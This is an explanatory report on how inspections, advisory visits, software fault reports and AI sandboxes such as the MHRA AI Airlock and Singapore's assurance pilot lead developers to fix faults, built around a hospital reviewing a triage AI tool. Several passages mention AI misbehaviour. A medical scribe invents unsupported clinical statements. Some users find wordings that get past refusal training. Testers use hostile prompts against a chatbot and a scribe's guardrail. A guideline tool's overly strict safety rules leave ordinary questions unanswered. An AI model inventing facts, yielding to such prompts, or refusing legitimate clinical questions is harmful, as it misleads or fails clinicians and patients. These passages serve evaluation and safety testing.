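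An agency can avoid the selection problem by picking workplaces at random. In 2012, Levine, Toffel and Johnson reported that randomised government inspections reduced worker injuries with no detectable loss of jobs. A 2016 review by Tompa and colleagues also found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries. Neither Levine's team nor the Washington researchers assigned consultations at random, so the evidence on actual harm is stronger for enforcement, though this may only be because researchers have tested advice less well.

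### Violations, self-checks and tax

Other studies measured outcomes less directly tied to harm, such as violations. Stafford (2011), in *Do 'Carrots' Work?*, examined almost 350,000 American sites that produce hazardous waste. In 2006, the number of advisory visits made by regional EPA offices ranged from 6 to nearly 1,500 per 100,000 regulated sites. Stafford tested whether sites in regions with more of these visits had fewer violations in 2007. Because inspectors find violations only at the sites they inspect, and tend to inspect sites where they expect trouble, Stafford estimated each site's chance of an inspection together with its chance of a violation.

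Advice seemed to help sites that produced between 100 and 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month. Two extra advisory visits per 1,000 regulated sites were associated with a drop of 1.7 percentage points in the chance of a violation, from about 19%. Larger producers showed no improvement. Perhaps they already knew the rules, or the advice was too basic for them.

This evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The result for the smaller sites is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. The measure of advice also varies only between the EPA's ten regions and does not show which sites received a visit, so other differences between the regions could explain the result.

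Small firms may well break rules because they don't know about them, and Stafford gives some examples. Fewer than half of New Hampshire's hazardous-waste producers met a training requirement, and state officials blamed a common belief that ordinary workplace-safety training met it. In Minnesota, Brehm and Hamilton found that ignorance explained failures to report toxic releases better than deliberate evasion did. Telling such firms about the rule directly would be faster and cheaper than fining them.

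Stafford also tested an idea behind the enforcement pyramid, that advice works better when firms fear penalties. The results were inconsistent. In states with higher average penalties, advice seemed to work better at the smallest sites and worse at the largest.

Earnhart and Glicksman (2015), in *Coercive vs. cooperative enforcement*, surveyed all 1,003 American chemical plants that discharged wastewater into rivers and other surface waters under federal permits, and got enough answers from 215 for the full analysis. Each plant got a score from 0 to 7 for how cooperative its relationship with the regulator was. It earned a point, for example, if it said that the regulator always treated it fairly, if it usually dealt with the same official, or if it had never gone over that official's head. The outcome was how often the plant audited its own wastewater compliance.

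Plants that had better relationships with regulators audited themselves more. In the best-fitting model, each additional point on the relationship rating was associated with about 24% more self-audits. Federal inspections were associated with fewer self-audits, and the researchers suspect that plants find these inspections heavy-handed.

The survey cannot show much about coercion, however. Some 97% of plants called the relationship generally cooperative, and only 2% had scores that leaned towards coercion, so Earnhart and Glicksman were in effect comparing friendly relationships with very friendly ones. Frequent audits could also be a cause of good relationships rather than a result, since an official will find it easier to get along with a plant that checks itself every month. The researchers ran statistical tests for this and found no sign of it, but those tests depend on assumptions about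 what else affects audits. Audits are also only a proxy for cleaner water, though a reasonable one, because Earnhart had found in earlier work with Harrington that plants that audit more comply better with their discharge limits.

The most striking figures in favour of starting with cooperation come from tax collection. In the quasi-experiment described in *Enhanced Enforcement Outcomes Through a Responsive Regulation Approach to Sales Tax Enforcement* (2017), officials worked closely with businesses that had evaded sales tax, and postponed harsher penalties depending on how well each business cooperated. This approach produced $322.19 in tax assessments for every dollar it cost, compared with $5.21 in groups where officials relied on deterrence alone. The gap may partly reflect how little it costs to contact a business. The officials also kept their penalties in reserve, so the result supports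 persuasion backed by a threat but is little evidence about persuasion alone. Tax is also unusually easy to check, because both sides can count the money.

Other studies are less favourable to cooperation. Harrison found that Canadian pulp and paper mills, whose regulators mostly cooperated with them, broke water-pollution rules more often than American mills did. Burby compared state erosion-control programs and concluded that the best performers tended to be highly coercive. Countries and states differ in many other ways, which could also affect these results. In a 2010 study of companies that police themselves, Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional deterrence.

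Raff and Earnhart (2018) found in their study of wastewater that coercive measures became less effective as the regulator's overall approach became more cooperative. This should worry anyone who wants to combine coaching with penalties. A hospital that has been patient with a vendor for two years might find that its first threat to suspend the tool has little effect. Results like these make Van der Heijden's mixed tally of how responsive regulation performs less surprising.

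### What carries over to AI review

Nearly all of these studies concern firms, such as painters and chemical plants discharging wastewater, that were already operating before anyone wrote to them or inspected them. A deployment review happens before the product is in use, and the reviewer can prevent that use.

Short and colleagues point out that the EPA cannot bar an uncertified contractor from the market, whereas the FDA can refuse to approve a drug or device. They are unsure whether warnings work better or worse when a regulator has this power. The power might make a warning more effective, but a company whose licence is at stake may also pay little attention to talk of fines and inspections, especially if it doubts that the regulator would ever withdraw the licence.

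The warning letter also seems to have worked by making contractors think an inspection was more likely. A vendor that has submitted its triage tool already knows the hospital will test it, so a reminder adds little. Fear of detection still matters for faults the committee's tests might miss. The vendor would take more care over those if it knew the committee kept a held-out test or planned to check the tool again after six months of use.

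The studies also provide more evidence about firms that do not know a rule than about firms that do not know how to meet it. Every contractor who read the letter could get a certificate by filling in a form. The vendor of the triage tool may know that the tool must work for patients with interpreters but have no idea why it fails. The vendor needs example cases, time and a retest rather than a letter. That is much closer to a consultation than to anything the EPA tried, and there is the least evidence about consultations.

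One older result is more encouraging for coaching. According to Earnhart and Glicksman, Burby and Paterson studied erosion rules in North Carolina and concluded that cooperation improved compliance with performance standards, which set a result, much more than compliance with standards that specify a design. The hospital's limit on missed heart attacks is a performance standard. It leaves the vendor to work out the method, so the hospital and vendor have much more to discuss than they would under a rule that every vendor must submit a certain document.

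The size of the firm probably matters too. The contractors were mostly small businesses without lawyers, and Stafford found gains from advice only at sites that produced less waste. A start-up with six engineers may not know what a hospital expects, and may gain a lot from an explanation. A large AI developer employs people to read the rules and could calculate the real chance of an inspection. Short and colleagues expect sophisticated companies to respond differently to threats, especially empty ones. A large developer may still need help with a fault it has never seen before, but none of these studies tested that kind of help.

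Measuring harm is also harder before release. Washington can count injuries because people are already at work. The triage tool is not in use yet, so the committee has to rely on tests, which a tool can pass with a cosmetic fix. Once hospitals use the tool, they could copy Washington's method and compare missed heart attacks before and after each audit or coaching session. The same selection bias would affect that comparison, and so few heart-attack patients speak through an interpreter that yearly figures for them could fluctuate as much as those for builders.

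Consultations may have done so poorly in mobile industries because a builder's hazards change with every new site, whereas advice about a guard on a factory machine stays useful for years. If so, advice about an AI model that changes every month could go out of date as fast as advice to a builder. Foley doesn't offer this explanation and says that the reasons still need study, and the difference between factories and building sites may be mostly chance.

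The EPA trial applies most directly to the problem of getting people to submit their tools for review at all. The unapproved AI tools that some hospital staff already use are like the uncertified contractors in that they are mostly unseen and may break a rule their users have never heard of. A hospital could run nearly the same experiment on its own departments. It would send a randomly chosen half a plain notice explaining how to register an AI tool, and send the other half the same notice with a sentence about spot checks. After four months it would count the registrations. It would also have to test the registered tools, because a completed form doesn't show that a tool works well.

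## Reporting faults so that developers fix them: evidence from software security

When a tool fails one of the hospital's tests, the committee has to describe the fault well enough for the vendor to fix it. People in software security have a lot of practice at this, having sent out warnings about more than a million faulty programs. They can often scan the same software months later to see whether the fault is still there, but like most of the researchers who studied inspectors, they rarely measure harm.

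### What a usable finding contains

"The tool is biased against patients with poor English" may be true, but an engineer could not do much with it. In a usable finding, the reviewer describes a fault that the vendor can reproduce, rates its severity and suggests a fix. The reviewer also names an owner, meaning the person responsible for the repair, and sets a date. For the triage tool, the committee might write:

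| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Fault | Version 3.2 rates 1 in 12 heart-attack patients with interpreters as non-urgent, compared with 1 in 50 overall. Ten sample notes follow, with the tool's settings and its rating for each. |
| Severity | High. A patient could have a heart attack in the waiting room. |
| Suggested fix | Most of the errors involve notes in the third person. Check how many of these the training data contains. |
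| Owner | The vendor's head of modelling |
| Date | Diagnosis in two weeks, corrected version in 90 days |

Software findings can be even more exact. Infer, a program that Facebook uses to check code, found a fault in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Its output gave the file, the line where a variable received its value, and the line, two below that, where OpenSSL would fail if the value was empty. Facebook reported 15 such faults to OpenSSL's developers, who fixed them all, according to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*.

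An AI model may give different answers to the same input, so the committee should also state how many times it ran each case. If the tool rates a note correctly on seven runs out of ten, a vendor who tries it once will probably see nothing wrong. Google has tried paying for reproducible reports. In June 2016 it raised its rewards for finding flaws in Android and offered 50% more for a working demonstration. The reports improved, according to Google's *Android Security 2016 Year In Review* (2017), though the higher basic rewards may have helped too.

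Google rated the severity of flaws on four levels, from low to critical, based on what an attacker could gain and how likely an attack was. According to Google's *Android Security 2014 Year in Review*, a moderate flaw could count as high if it got a lot of press coverage, because "user fear is a real harm". A hospital should probably not copy this rule, since the fault that makes the news may not be the one that injures the most patients.

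### Google Play: warnings, then deadlines

The largest program of this kind is App Security Improvement, which Google runs for Google Play, its store for Android apps. *Enhancing App Security on Google Play* (Davis, 2016) describes how it works. Google scans every app before accepting it and keeps scanning those already in the store. If the scan finds a known fault, the developer gets an email and an alert in the store's console, with a link to instructions for fixing it and usually a timeline. The fault counts as fixed if the alert is gone a few hours after the developer uploads a new version. Because the same scan finds the fault and tests the repair, a cosmetic fix might pass.

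Many of these faults are easy to fix. For example, some developers switch off an app's check of security certificates to make testing easier, and forget to switch it back on. Anyone who controls the network can then intercept the app's traffic. The developer only has to restore the check.

In July 2014, Google began sending developers automated warnings about faults in their apps, without deadlines for fixing them. In 2015 it gave developers 90 days from the first announcement of a fault, and after that it refused new apps and updates that contained it. Unfixed apps already in the store stayed available, according to Google's *Android Security 2015 Year In Review* (2016).

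Google counted over 25,000 repaired apps after the first warnings and over 100,000 in 2015. *App Security Improvements* (Mishra, 2017) reports that by January 2017 more than 90,000 developers had repaired over 275,000 apps. *Android Security Improvement update* (Mutchler and Kelly, 2019) puts the total since the program began at more than 1,000,000.

It is hard to tell how much the deadlines contributed to the jump in 2015, because Google also started looking for more faults that year, with a better scanner, and the first figure covers only a few months. The next year, the deadline stayed at 90 days while Google went from checking for 8 kinds of fault to 26, and the count of repaired apps rose almost as steeply. In 2018, with deadlines still in force, the count for the year was only about 75,000. The totals seem to depend heavily on how many kinds of fault Google looks for and how common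 they are.

Google's totals leave out the developers who received a warning and did nothing, so they are not enough to judge whether the deadlines worked. There is also no control group. Google ran several campaigns without deadlines in 2016, but these were for faults that might not put users at immediate risk, so developers had less reason to hurry anyway. Google could have settled the question by randomly giving half of the developers with the same fault a deadline and the other half only a warning. In its 2014 review, Google advised against using absolute counts to judge risk on Android, because they rise as Android grows.

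The deadline also puts no pressure on a developer who never wants to publish another update. It is as if the hospital refused the vendor's next version while nurses kept using the faulty one. A developer who is struggling to fix one flaw may even have to delay fixes for others.

Outside studies suggest that developers are slow to fix faults when left to themselves. *A Study on the Vulnerabilities of Mobile Apps associated with Software Modules* (2017) rechecked vulnerable Android apps after six months. Developers had fixed every fault in 18.5% of the top free apps, 6.4% of the top paid ones and under 5% of apps picked at random. *Too Quiet in the Library* (2019) looked at popular apps built on outdated code libraries. Library developers released a security patch about 55 days after a flaw was reported, but app developers took another 529 days on average to install it, and that average excludes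 apps that nobody fixed. Neither study tests Google's program, because Google may never have warned the developers about these faults.

Some apps no longer have an owner. *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (2026) examined apps that control household devices. The researchers offered their findings to Google's program, whose staff replied that they accepted reports only about Google's own products. The researchers then emailed the developers of 14,635 apps and got 135 replies, about 1%. Eleven vendors were working on fixes and nine took their apps off Google Play. Most of the apps had already left the store, so the low response rate is not surprising, but people may still have them on their phones. Before buying a tool, a hospital should find out who will fix it if the vendor closes.

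One of Google's practices would transfer easily to AI review. From 2017 it paid outsiders to find flaws in popular apps, and it used their reports to write new scans for every app in the store. Once the committee finds the interpreter fault in one triage tool, it can likewise test all the others for the same fault. According to Android Authority's *Google Play will no longer pay to discover vulnerabilities* (2024), Google ended the payments in August 2024 and said researchers were reporting fewer flaws it could act on. The latest entry in Google's list of scanning campaigns is from February 2022.

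### Infer and the timing of a warning

Developers may ignore even a precise finding if it reaches them at the wrong moment. Facebook's engineers first ran Infer once a night on all the code of the company's Android app. The Infer team reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 faults to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, but almost nobody acted on them. The team then had Infer check each code change while other programmers were reviewing it, and post its warnings as comments in the review. The fix rate rose from near zero to over 70%, though an earlier Facebook post reported around 80%.

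The developers were less surprised than the Infer team. They explained that when they get a warning about old code, they have to drop what they are doing and remember how that code works, whereas during a review they already have the code in mind. The nightly warnings also often went to the wrong person. Whoever wrote the faulty code might have left the company, and the developer who got the warning might never have worked on that code.

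This comparison did not isolate the effect of timing. The analysis and the rate of false alarms, which the team put at under 20%, were the same, but developers saw different sets of warnings. During a review, Infer normally shows only the faults that the new change would introduce. The nightly list covered the whole app, and a developer may reasonably care less about an old fault that has never caused visible trouble. Facebook also counts a warning as acted on when the programmer changes the code so that the warning disappears, which does not prove that the fault was real or that the repair was good. Still, the gap is too large to be due to chance, even with so few nightly warnings. But timing is not the only factor, since OpenSSL's developers fixed all 15 of their faults after another company reported them.

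A hospital that spends three months on a review and then sends the vendor one long report repeats Facebook's first attempt. By then the engineers may be working on the next version. The committee could instead confirm each serious finding and send it immediately. When the vendor submits an update, the committee could start with the patients whom the old version rated correctly and the new one rates incorrectly, because the engineers will remember what they just changed.

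### Experiments on warning strangers

Facebook was warning its own developers, but someone who finds a flaw on the internet usually has to write to a stranger. Several teams have run experiments on how best to do this.

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, notified thousands of organisations about problems in their networks, such as industrial control systems that anyone could reach online. They varied whom they contacted, how much detail they gave, whether they linked to a website and whether they translated the message. Writing to the network's registered contact, with the details in the message, worked best. It led to significantly more repairs than no notice, but most recipients did nothing, many of those who acted fixed only part of the problem, and sending the notice again did not help.

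A stronger measure is to cut people off from the internet until they fix the fault. A European internet provider did this to some of its home customers in late 2017, and Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied the result in *Tell Me You Fixed It*. The 1,688 customers in the study had devices that attackers could use to flood other people's systems with traffic. The provider quarantined some of them, so nearly every web page they tried to open led to an explanation of the problem and how to fix it. It had only 100 places in quarantine, many taken up by more urgent cases. When those ran out, it emailed customers the same information, and when it reached its limit for emails, it did nothing about the rest. The provider worked through the customers in random order, so the three groups were roughly comparable.

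Scans the following month no longer found the fault for 87% of the quarantined customers, 76% of those who got only an email and over half of those who were not notified. The last figure is high partly because some devices drop off the network for other reasons. Compared with no notice, email added perhaps 20 to 25 percentage points, and quarantine added another 11. As in the EPA's trial with contractors, most of the gain came from telling people about the problem. Some of the extra 11 points may come from better delivery, since a customer can overlook an email but not a blocked connection. Most customers could release themselves from quarantine by filling in a form, whether or not they had fixed anything.

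About 16% of the notified customers were unwilling to fix the fault because they did not want to change how they used their device. The fault mainly endangered other people, so these customers had little to gain from fixing it. A vendor could also have little to gain from fixing a tool that fails patients at a hospital that has already paid for it.

The results for hacked websites look better, but the evidence is weaker. *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016) followed 760,935 break-ins that Google detected over a year. Help Net Security's *Solutions for the hijacked websites problem* reports that 75% of owners cleaned up their site when they had registered with Google and received an email, compared with 54% after Google showed visitors a browser warning and 43% after a warning in search results. The emails included repair advice, which may well have helped. But owners who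 register are probably more attentive already, the same selection bias that makes coached vendors look good. Some owners cheated by removing the harmful code until Google lifted its warning, then putting it back. In 2016 Google started refusing to review such sites again for 30 days.

A hospital therefore has reason to settle early who will be responsible for handling findings. The contract can name an engineer to receive them and a manager who will get them if the engineer does not reply.

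### Approval boards

Some companies require a board from outside the team to approve each significant change to their software. DORA, a research program that surveys people who build software, studied this practice in its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report. Teams that needed outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and DORA found no evidence that a more formal approval process was associated with fewer failed changes. It recommended review by colleagues during development, backed by automated tests, which is close to how Facebook uses Infer.

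These are correlations from survey responses in which people described their own teams. DORA measures performance partly by how fast and how often a team releases software, so a board that meets once a week will lower a team's score even if its decisions are excellent. Companies may have set up boards because they had a run of failures, or because failures in their software would do serious harm, as at a bank. A board could also prevent one disaster a decade without visibly changing the share of changes that fail. The findings give a hospital reason to doubt approvals by people who only read a summary, but they provide little evidence about a committee that runs its own tests.

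### More findings than repairs

AI has made faults much easier to find since 2025, but repairs were already lagging. In 2019 Çetin and colleagues described a growing gap between how much researchers could learn about vulnerable systems and how much of it anyone used. In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues concluded from the first notification experiments that warnings help a fair number of operators but leave the vast majority of systems unpatched.

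The gap will probably widen as faults become easier to find, because someone still has to check every report, write a fix and release it. A large company can assign more engineers to this work, at least for a while, but a volunteer who maintains a code library in the evenings cannot.

Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, so the order in which developers fix them matters more than how many are reported. A hospital that uses AI to test the triage tool could produce 500 findings in an afternoon, and a vendor with six engineers might start with the easiest. The committee should merge findings with the same cause, put the most dangerous first and perhaps hold back the trivial ones until the vendor has dealt with the dangerous ones. It should also judge its own work by how many serious faults vendors repair, because counting findings would reward it for sending more.

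### Faults that have no line number

Infer could point to a line in OpenSSL because a programmer had written the fault there. Parts of the triage tool are ordinary software and can have the same kind of fault. If the tool reads Fahrenheit temperatures as Celsius, or truncates notes after 2,000 characters, an engineer can find the line and correct it. The cut-off score for "urgent" is just as easy to find, but changing it affects every patient. A lower cut-off would catch more heart attacks among patients with interpreters, but would also move more people with indigestion to the front of the queue.

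The interpreter fault comes from the model's weights, the numbers that the vendor's training process adjusted, so there is no faulty line of code to correct, and no single weight is wrong. The vendor can add third-person notes to the training data and retrain the model, but this may change how the model treats other patients. Notes about small children are also in the third person, because parents speak for them, and the new version might start to get those wrong. The vendor and the committee therefore both have to repeat all their tests after such a repair.

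Sometimes the fault is outside the tool. If nurses write shorter notes when they work through an interpreter, the detail that would reveal a heart attack may never reach the model, and the hospital has to change how nurses take notes. Other faults have no known complete remedy. Developers can train a language model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, but users keep finding wordings that get past the training.

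For a fault in ordinary code, the committee may need to report only one example and a line number. For a fault in the weights, it should report an error rate for a defined group of patients, because a vendor given ten sample notes could correct those and change little else. It should also present its suggested fix as a guess. Google can ask for repairs within 90 days because the developer usually just has to install a corrected library or change a few lines. If nobody knows how to remove the fault, the same deadline mainly encourages a cosmetic fix. The committee would do better to set a date after which nurses stop using the tool for the affected patients.

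## Testing alongside the applicant: AI assurance pilots and sandboxes

So far the hospital's committee has, on its own, tested the triage tool and then told the vendor what it found, but the two could plan and run the tests together. Regulatory sandboxes work roughly this way. They are supervised programmes in which a regulator and firms test products together, usually without the regulator granting approval. Other programmes pair firms with private testers to provide assurance, meaning testing and evidence intended to justify trust in a system. Two of the best-documented programmes, in Singapore and the UK, have no power to refuse a product, so they come close to coaching without gatekeeping.

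### From admission to exit report

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. About 40 developers applied for the first round, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). The MHRA looked for products that were innovative, raised a regulatory problem and were ready to test. Two staff members assessed each application, and the team shortlisted nine and chose five. Developers who wanted to test on data had to bring their own data and testing environment. Four of the five chosen developers finished, and the other became insolvent.

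The developer and the regulator then agree on what to test, and write a plan with hypotheses, methods and a timetable. For the triage tool, the hospital and the vendor might agree to measure how often it rates heart-attack patients with interpreters as non-urgent. They might also agree on how many notes to test and how large a gap would count as a fault. Settling this in advance makes it harder for either side to redefine success after seeing the results.

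The Airlock offers three settings for the tests. In a simulation workshop, regulators, clinicians and engineers talk through invented scenarios. In virtual testing, the developer runs the model on real or synthetic data. In real-world testing, the product runs in a clinic but nobody acts on its output, much as in Duke's silent evaluations.

The regulator had less access than "joint testing" suggests. In the first round, the MHRA's team did not review the products' technical files or see the datasets the developers used. In the second, the developers ran all the virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The MHRA helped shape the hypotheses and advised on methods. A hospital that wants to rely on such results should run at least some of the tests itself.

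Most of the coaching happens while results are coming in. Project teams in the first round met at least once a week, so a developer could change its product halfway through. This is useful, but early and late results may describe different versions of the product, so every result needs a version number. At the end, the developer writes a case study and the regulator publishes it with its own conclusions, but the product does not receive approval.

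### Singapore's assurance pilot

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's digital regulator, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. Twelve of the applications served the organisations' own staff and five served outsiders.

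For its assurance pilot, the AI Verify Foundation accepted only applications that were live or due to go live, and required someone other than the builder or user to test them. The testers had to examine the whole application, not just the language model inside it. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) explains that connecting a model to an organisation's data and processes adds places where something can fail. For example, an accurate summary is no use to a hospital if the software around the model fetched the wrong patient's record.

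One of the applications, from Changi General Hospital in Singapore, summarises colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommends next steps based on American guidelines. The hospital's partner in the pilot was the technology company SoftServe. According to AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), the tests checked whether the summaries were accurate and whether the recommendations were clinically safe and followed the guidelines. The two design lessons were that the application should cite the source text behind each fact or recommendation, so that a doctor can check it quickly, and that it should automatically send cases with low confidence scores to a person. Sending those cases to a person helps only if the application's errors tend to have low scores, because a misread report with a high score would not be sent for review.

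Another case, in AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025), concerned a chatbot that answers questions from a document. The testers began with questions the document covers directly, and checked the answers for accuracy and correct citations. They then asked relevant questions the document covers only partly or not at all, to see whether the chatbot made something up, refused or gave inconsistent answers. Finally, they tried to break the chatbot with hostile prompts they had developed on other models.

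These stages help to locate a fault. A chatbot that fails at the first stage has trouble finding or reading the right passage, while one that fails only at the second does not recognise the limits of what it has read. The hospital could test the triage tool in a similar order, first with clear notes, then with incomplete ones and finally with misleading ones.

The pilot's main purpose was to collect good practice in testing, so most of its findings are about method. Participants seldom used ready-made benchmarks, except to check customer-facing applications for harmful content. None of them had a suitable dataset ready, so people and AI had to produce realistic and difficult test cases. AI Verify Foundation recommends checking the steps inside an application as well as its final output. The triage tool's vendor, for example, could check which symptoms the tool extracted from a note before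 rating it. If the tool did not register "daughter says he feels pressure in his chest" as chest pain, the fault would lie in how it reads notes, and adjusting the ratings would not fix it.

AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* reports that participants also asked for standards under which two testers of the same system would reach the same result, and that some wanted a scheme to accredit testing firms. They probably asked because they did not already trust each other's results. The foundation could find out how much results differ by having several firms test the same application independently.

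The pilot has obvious gaps as a study of safety. It recorded what firms tested, how they did it and what they thought they had learned, but it did not track whether the applications later harmed anyone, and it had no comparison group of similar untested applications.

Singapore turned the pilot into a permanent Global AI Assurance Sandbox in July 2025. Testing lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The sandbox does not grant regulatory approval. It admits only applications that would teach the organisers something new.

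### The AI Airlock's first four products

SmartGuideline, made by the company AutoMedica, was one of the four products that completed the MHRA's first round. A doctor types in a question and the tool answers from official British guidelines. Language models sometimes invent plausible answers (hallucinations). To prevent this, SmartGuideline first retrieves the relevant passages and then has the model answer from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. AutoMedica tested how well this worked by comparing the tool with ChatGPT-4o.

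People checked every answer by hand. An early version of SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations in 413 answers, while ChatGPT produced 6 in 80 (7.5%). But SmartGuideline failed to answer 35 questions (8.5%), while ChatGPT answered every question it was given. SmartGuideline's safety rules were so strict that it struggled with slightly different wording. It also had access only to treatment guidelines, although many questions were about drugs.

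AutoMedica then added information from the national drug formulary and redesigned the interface. The next version left 5 of 436 questions unanswered (1.1%) and still produced no hallucinations. ChatGPT produced 23 hallucinations in 436 answers (5.3%). Doctors in this study did not know which system they were using.

This is a good example of joint testing leading to a better product, but the numbers have limits. With no hallucinations in 436 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, or 1 in 145, which would matter if thousands of doctors used the tool every day. AutoMedica did not have time to compare the tool with the more relevant alternative, doctors looking things up in the usual way. The drop in unanswered questions is convincing only if the second set of questions was new to the developer. Some problems with wording also remained. The tool could list signs that a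 patient with a leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

AutoMedica's case study treats an unanswered question as carrying no clinical risk, because the doctor receives no information to act on. This seems too generous, since a busy doctor who gets no answer may guess instead of looking for one elsewhere.

The MHRA learned something different from each of the other three products. Newton's Tree tested a system that monitors how AI tools perform in hospitals. It reviewed 180 reports at two hospitals and found that clinicians at one of them relied too heavily on the AI, partly because of tiredness and time pressure. Testing the AI tool alone would not have revealed this. Philips used a language model to write 4,000 artificial radiology reports and tried to judge their quality. The MHRA acknowledges that the tests drew on a dataset that had also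 been used to train the model, contrary to good practice. OncoFlow compared ways of explaining an AI's suggestions to cancer specialists.

### The second phase: seven products

Fifty-one developers applied for the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, and the MHRA chose seven products, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Three went through all the settings, and the other four were included only in workshops.

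One of the three was TORTUS, an AI scribe that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It is a Class I medical device, the lowest risk class, which its maker can certify without an outside check. That class suits software that only takes notes, but a scribe can also write things that nobody said. One draft stated that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, although nothing in the conversation supported this. A doctor who read it might wrongly dismiss an asbestos-related lung disease. The company wanted to know how often its notes contained unsupported statements that could influence a clinical decision, such as a diagnosis or prescription.

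TORTUS has two safeguards. "The Shell" compares each part of the note with the transcript and removes or rewrites anything unsupported. The "Context Guardrail" screens the extra text a doctor can type in and blocks instructions such as a request for a diagnosis. The company tested every combination of the two on simulated and real consultations. It added prompts designed to make the scribe misbehave to the simulated ones, and processed the real ones in parallel with normal use, without storing any patient data. The figures show the share of notes with at least one statement of the kind described above.

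| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| The Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

Both safeguards worked in the simulations, but in real consultations only the Shell had a statistically significant effect on how much of each note was out of scope. The guardrail probably had no such effect because doctors rarely try to trick their scribe. It may still be worth having against rare misuse, but a buyer who saw only the simulated results would have overestimated its benefit. Experts advising the MHRA similarly warned that manufacturers may optimise for rare conditions and miss the variety of ordinary use.

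Even with both safeguards on, one in five real notes contained at least one problematic statement. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because the statements made up only about 1% of the text and a language model decided which ones counted. It flagged, for example, invented advice to seek help if symptoms got worse. Still, the company relies on doctors to catch the remaining errors, and people at the MHRA's workshops thought users would check less carefully as they came to trust the product.

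TORTUS had built and deployed both safeguards before it joined the Airlock, so the tests showed how well an existing product worked. They are not evidence that the sandbox made the product safer, and they did not measure whether any patient was harmed.

The workshops were less rigorous, but the regulator learned some useful things from them. Numan, which runs a weight-loss programme, asked when its AI health coach would become a medical device rather than a wellbeing product. Workshop participants gave a lot of weight to disclaimers and the wording of the product's stated purpose when they discussed this in the abstract, but cared much more about what the coach did once they looked at concrete versions of it. General diet tips seemed fine to them, but explaining a patient's own blood results seemed medical. They also noticed that features that were harmless separately, such as a long memory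 and access to blood tests, could be riskier together.

Another workshop considered DeepX AI, which helps sort skin lesions that may be cancerous. If the company stopped requiring a clinician to confirm the AI's result, the product could become much riskier even though the model hadn't changed. AI reviewers therefore have good reason to ask about changes in how people use a system as well as changes to the model.

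### What the evaluators measured

The MHRA paid for independent evaluations of both phases, and the University of Nottingham evaluated the first. Its team held 29 interview sessions with 25 people, ran focus groups, watched meetings and read the programme's documents. Developers found the process open and collaborative, and said it had improved their approach to safety testing. They had expected to do much of this work eventually, so the Airlock may mainly have led them to do it sooner. The short timetable limited how deeply they could test.

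The research agency Woodnewton evaluated the second phase through interviews, observation and surveys. Participants were very satisfied overall, though some found the workshops too theoretical or dominated by people with more regulatory expertise. Technical experts wanted 6 to 12 months for testing. The most consistent complaint was that the Airlock had not yet produced clear guidance for people who had not taken part.

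These methods suit questions about learning and satisfaction, but they cannot establish whether patients were safer. A developer may enjoy working with the regulator without making a better product. The MHRA turned away 44 of the 51 applicants in the second phase, which gave it a starting point for a comparison group. It could at least have asked those applicants a year later what they had tested and changed without its help.

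The government has kept expanding the programme. In April 2026 the MHRA announced £1.2 million a year until 2029, or about £170,000 per product if the money covered seven products a year. In October, applications opened for a third phase, about monitoring devices after release, and ministers accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on medical AI, according to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). The MHRA promised draft guidance by December on how manufacturers should manage changes to AI devices, a subject the Airlock had examined. A separate Airlock for mental health products, run with the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service, followed in November, according to the MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026).

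The promised guidance partly addresses Woodnewton's main complaint, and sandboxes should be judged by results of this kind. It is hard to know how much the Airlock contributed to the guidance, because the commission also consulted patients, clinicians and industry.

### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives developers stronger reasons to join a sandbox. As adopted in 2024, it gave every member state until August 2026 to set up at least one. Under Article 57, a developer that completes the programme receives an exit report and can ask for written proof of what it did there. It may use both when applying to have its product certified, and the certifying bodies must take them "positively into account". The developer also avoids fines under the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, although it remains liable for any damage. The authority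 can stop the testing if it finds a serious risk that cannot be reduced.

An EU exit report can therefore help a product onto the market, whereas SmartGuideline's case study has no formal effect. The prospect of that help probably attracts firms that would not join just to learn. It also gives them a reason to hide faults and makes it harder for the authority to write a frank report about a firm it has spent months helping.

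Spain started early, creating the legal basis for a sandbox in 2023 and selecting 12 high-risk AI systems for it in April 2025. In December 2025 its AI supervisory agency published 16 guides to complying with the Act, based partly on the sandbox. The guides let other companies benefit from the lessons of the sandbox, which the Airlock had not done well enough. But they cannot show whether the 12 systems became safer, or whether the sandbox was the reason.

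### Two reviews with something to withhold

Stanford University offers two examples of supportive reviews in which the reviewer could also say no. The first covered research proposals rather than finished systems. *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi, Magnus and colleagues, 2021) describes a board that examined grant applications to a large AI programme at the university. Researchers had to write down how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. A panel of academics commented, and the researchers revised their plans. They got no money until they had finished the process.

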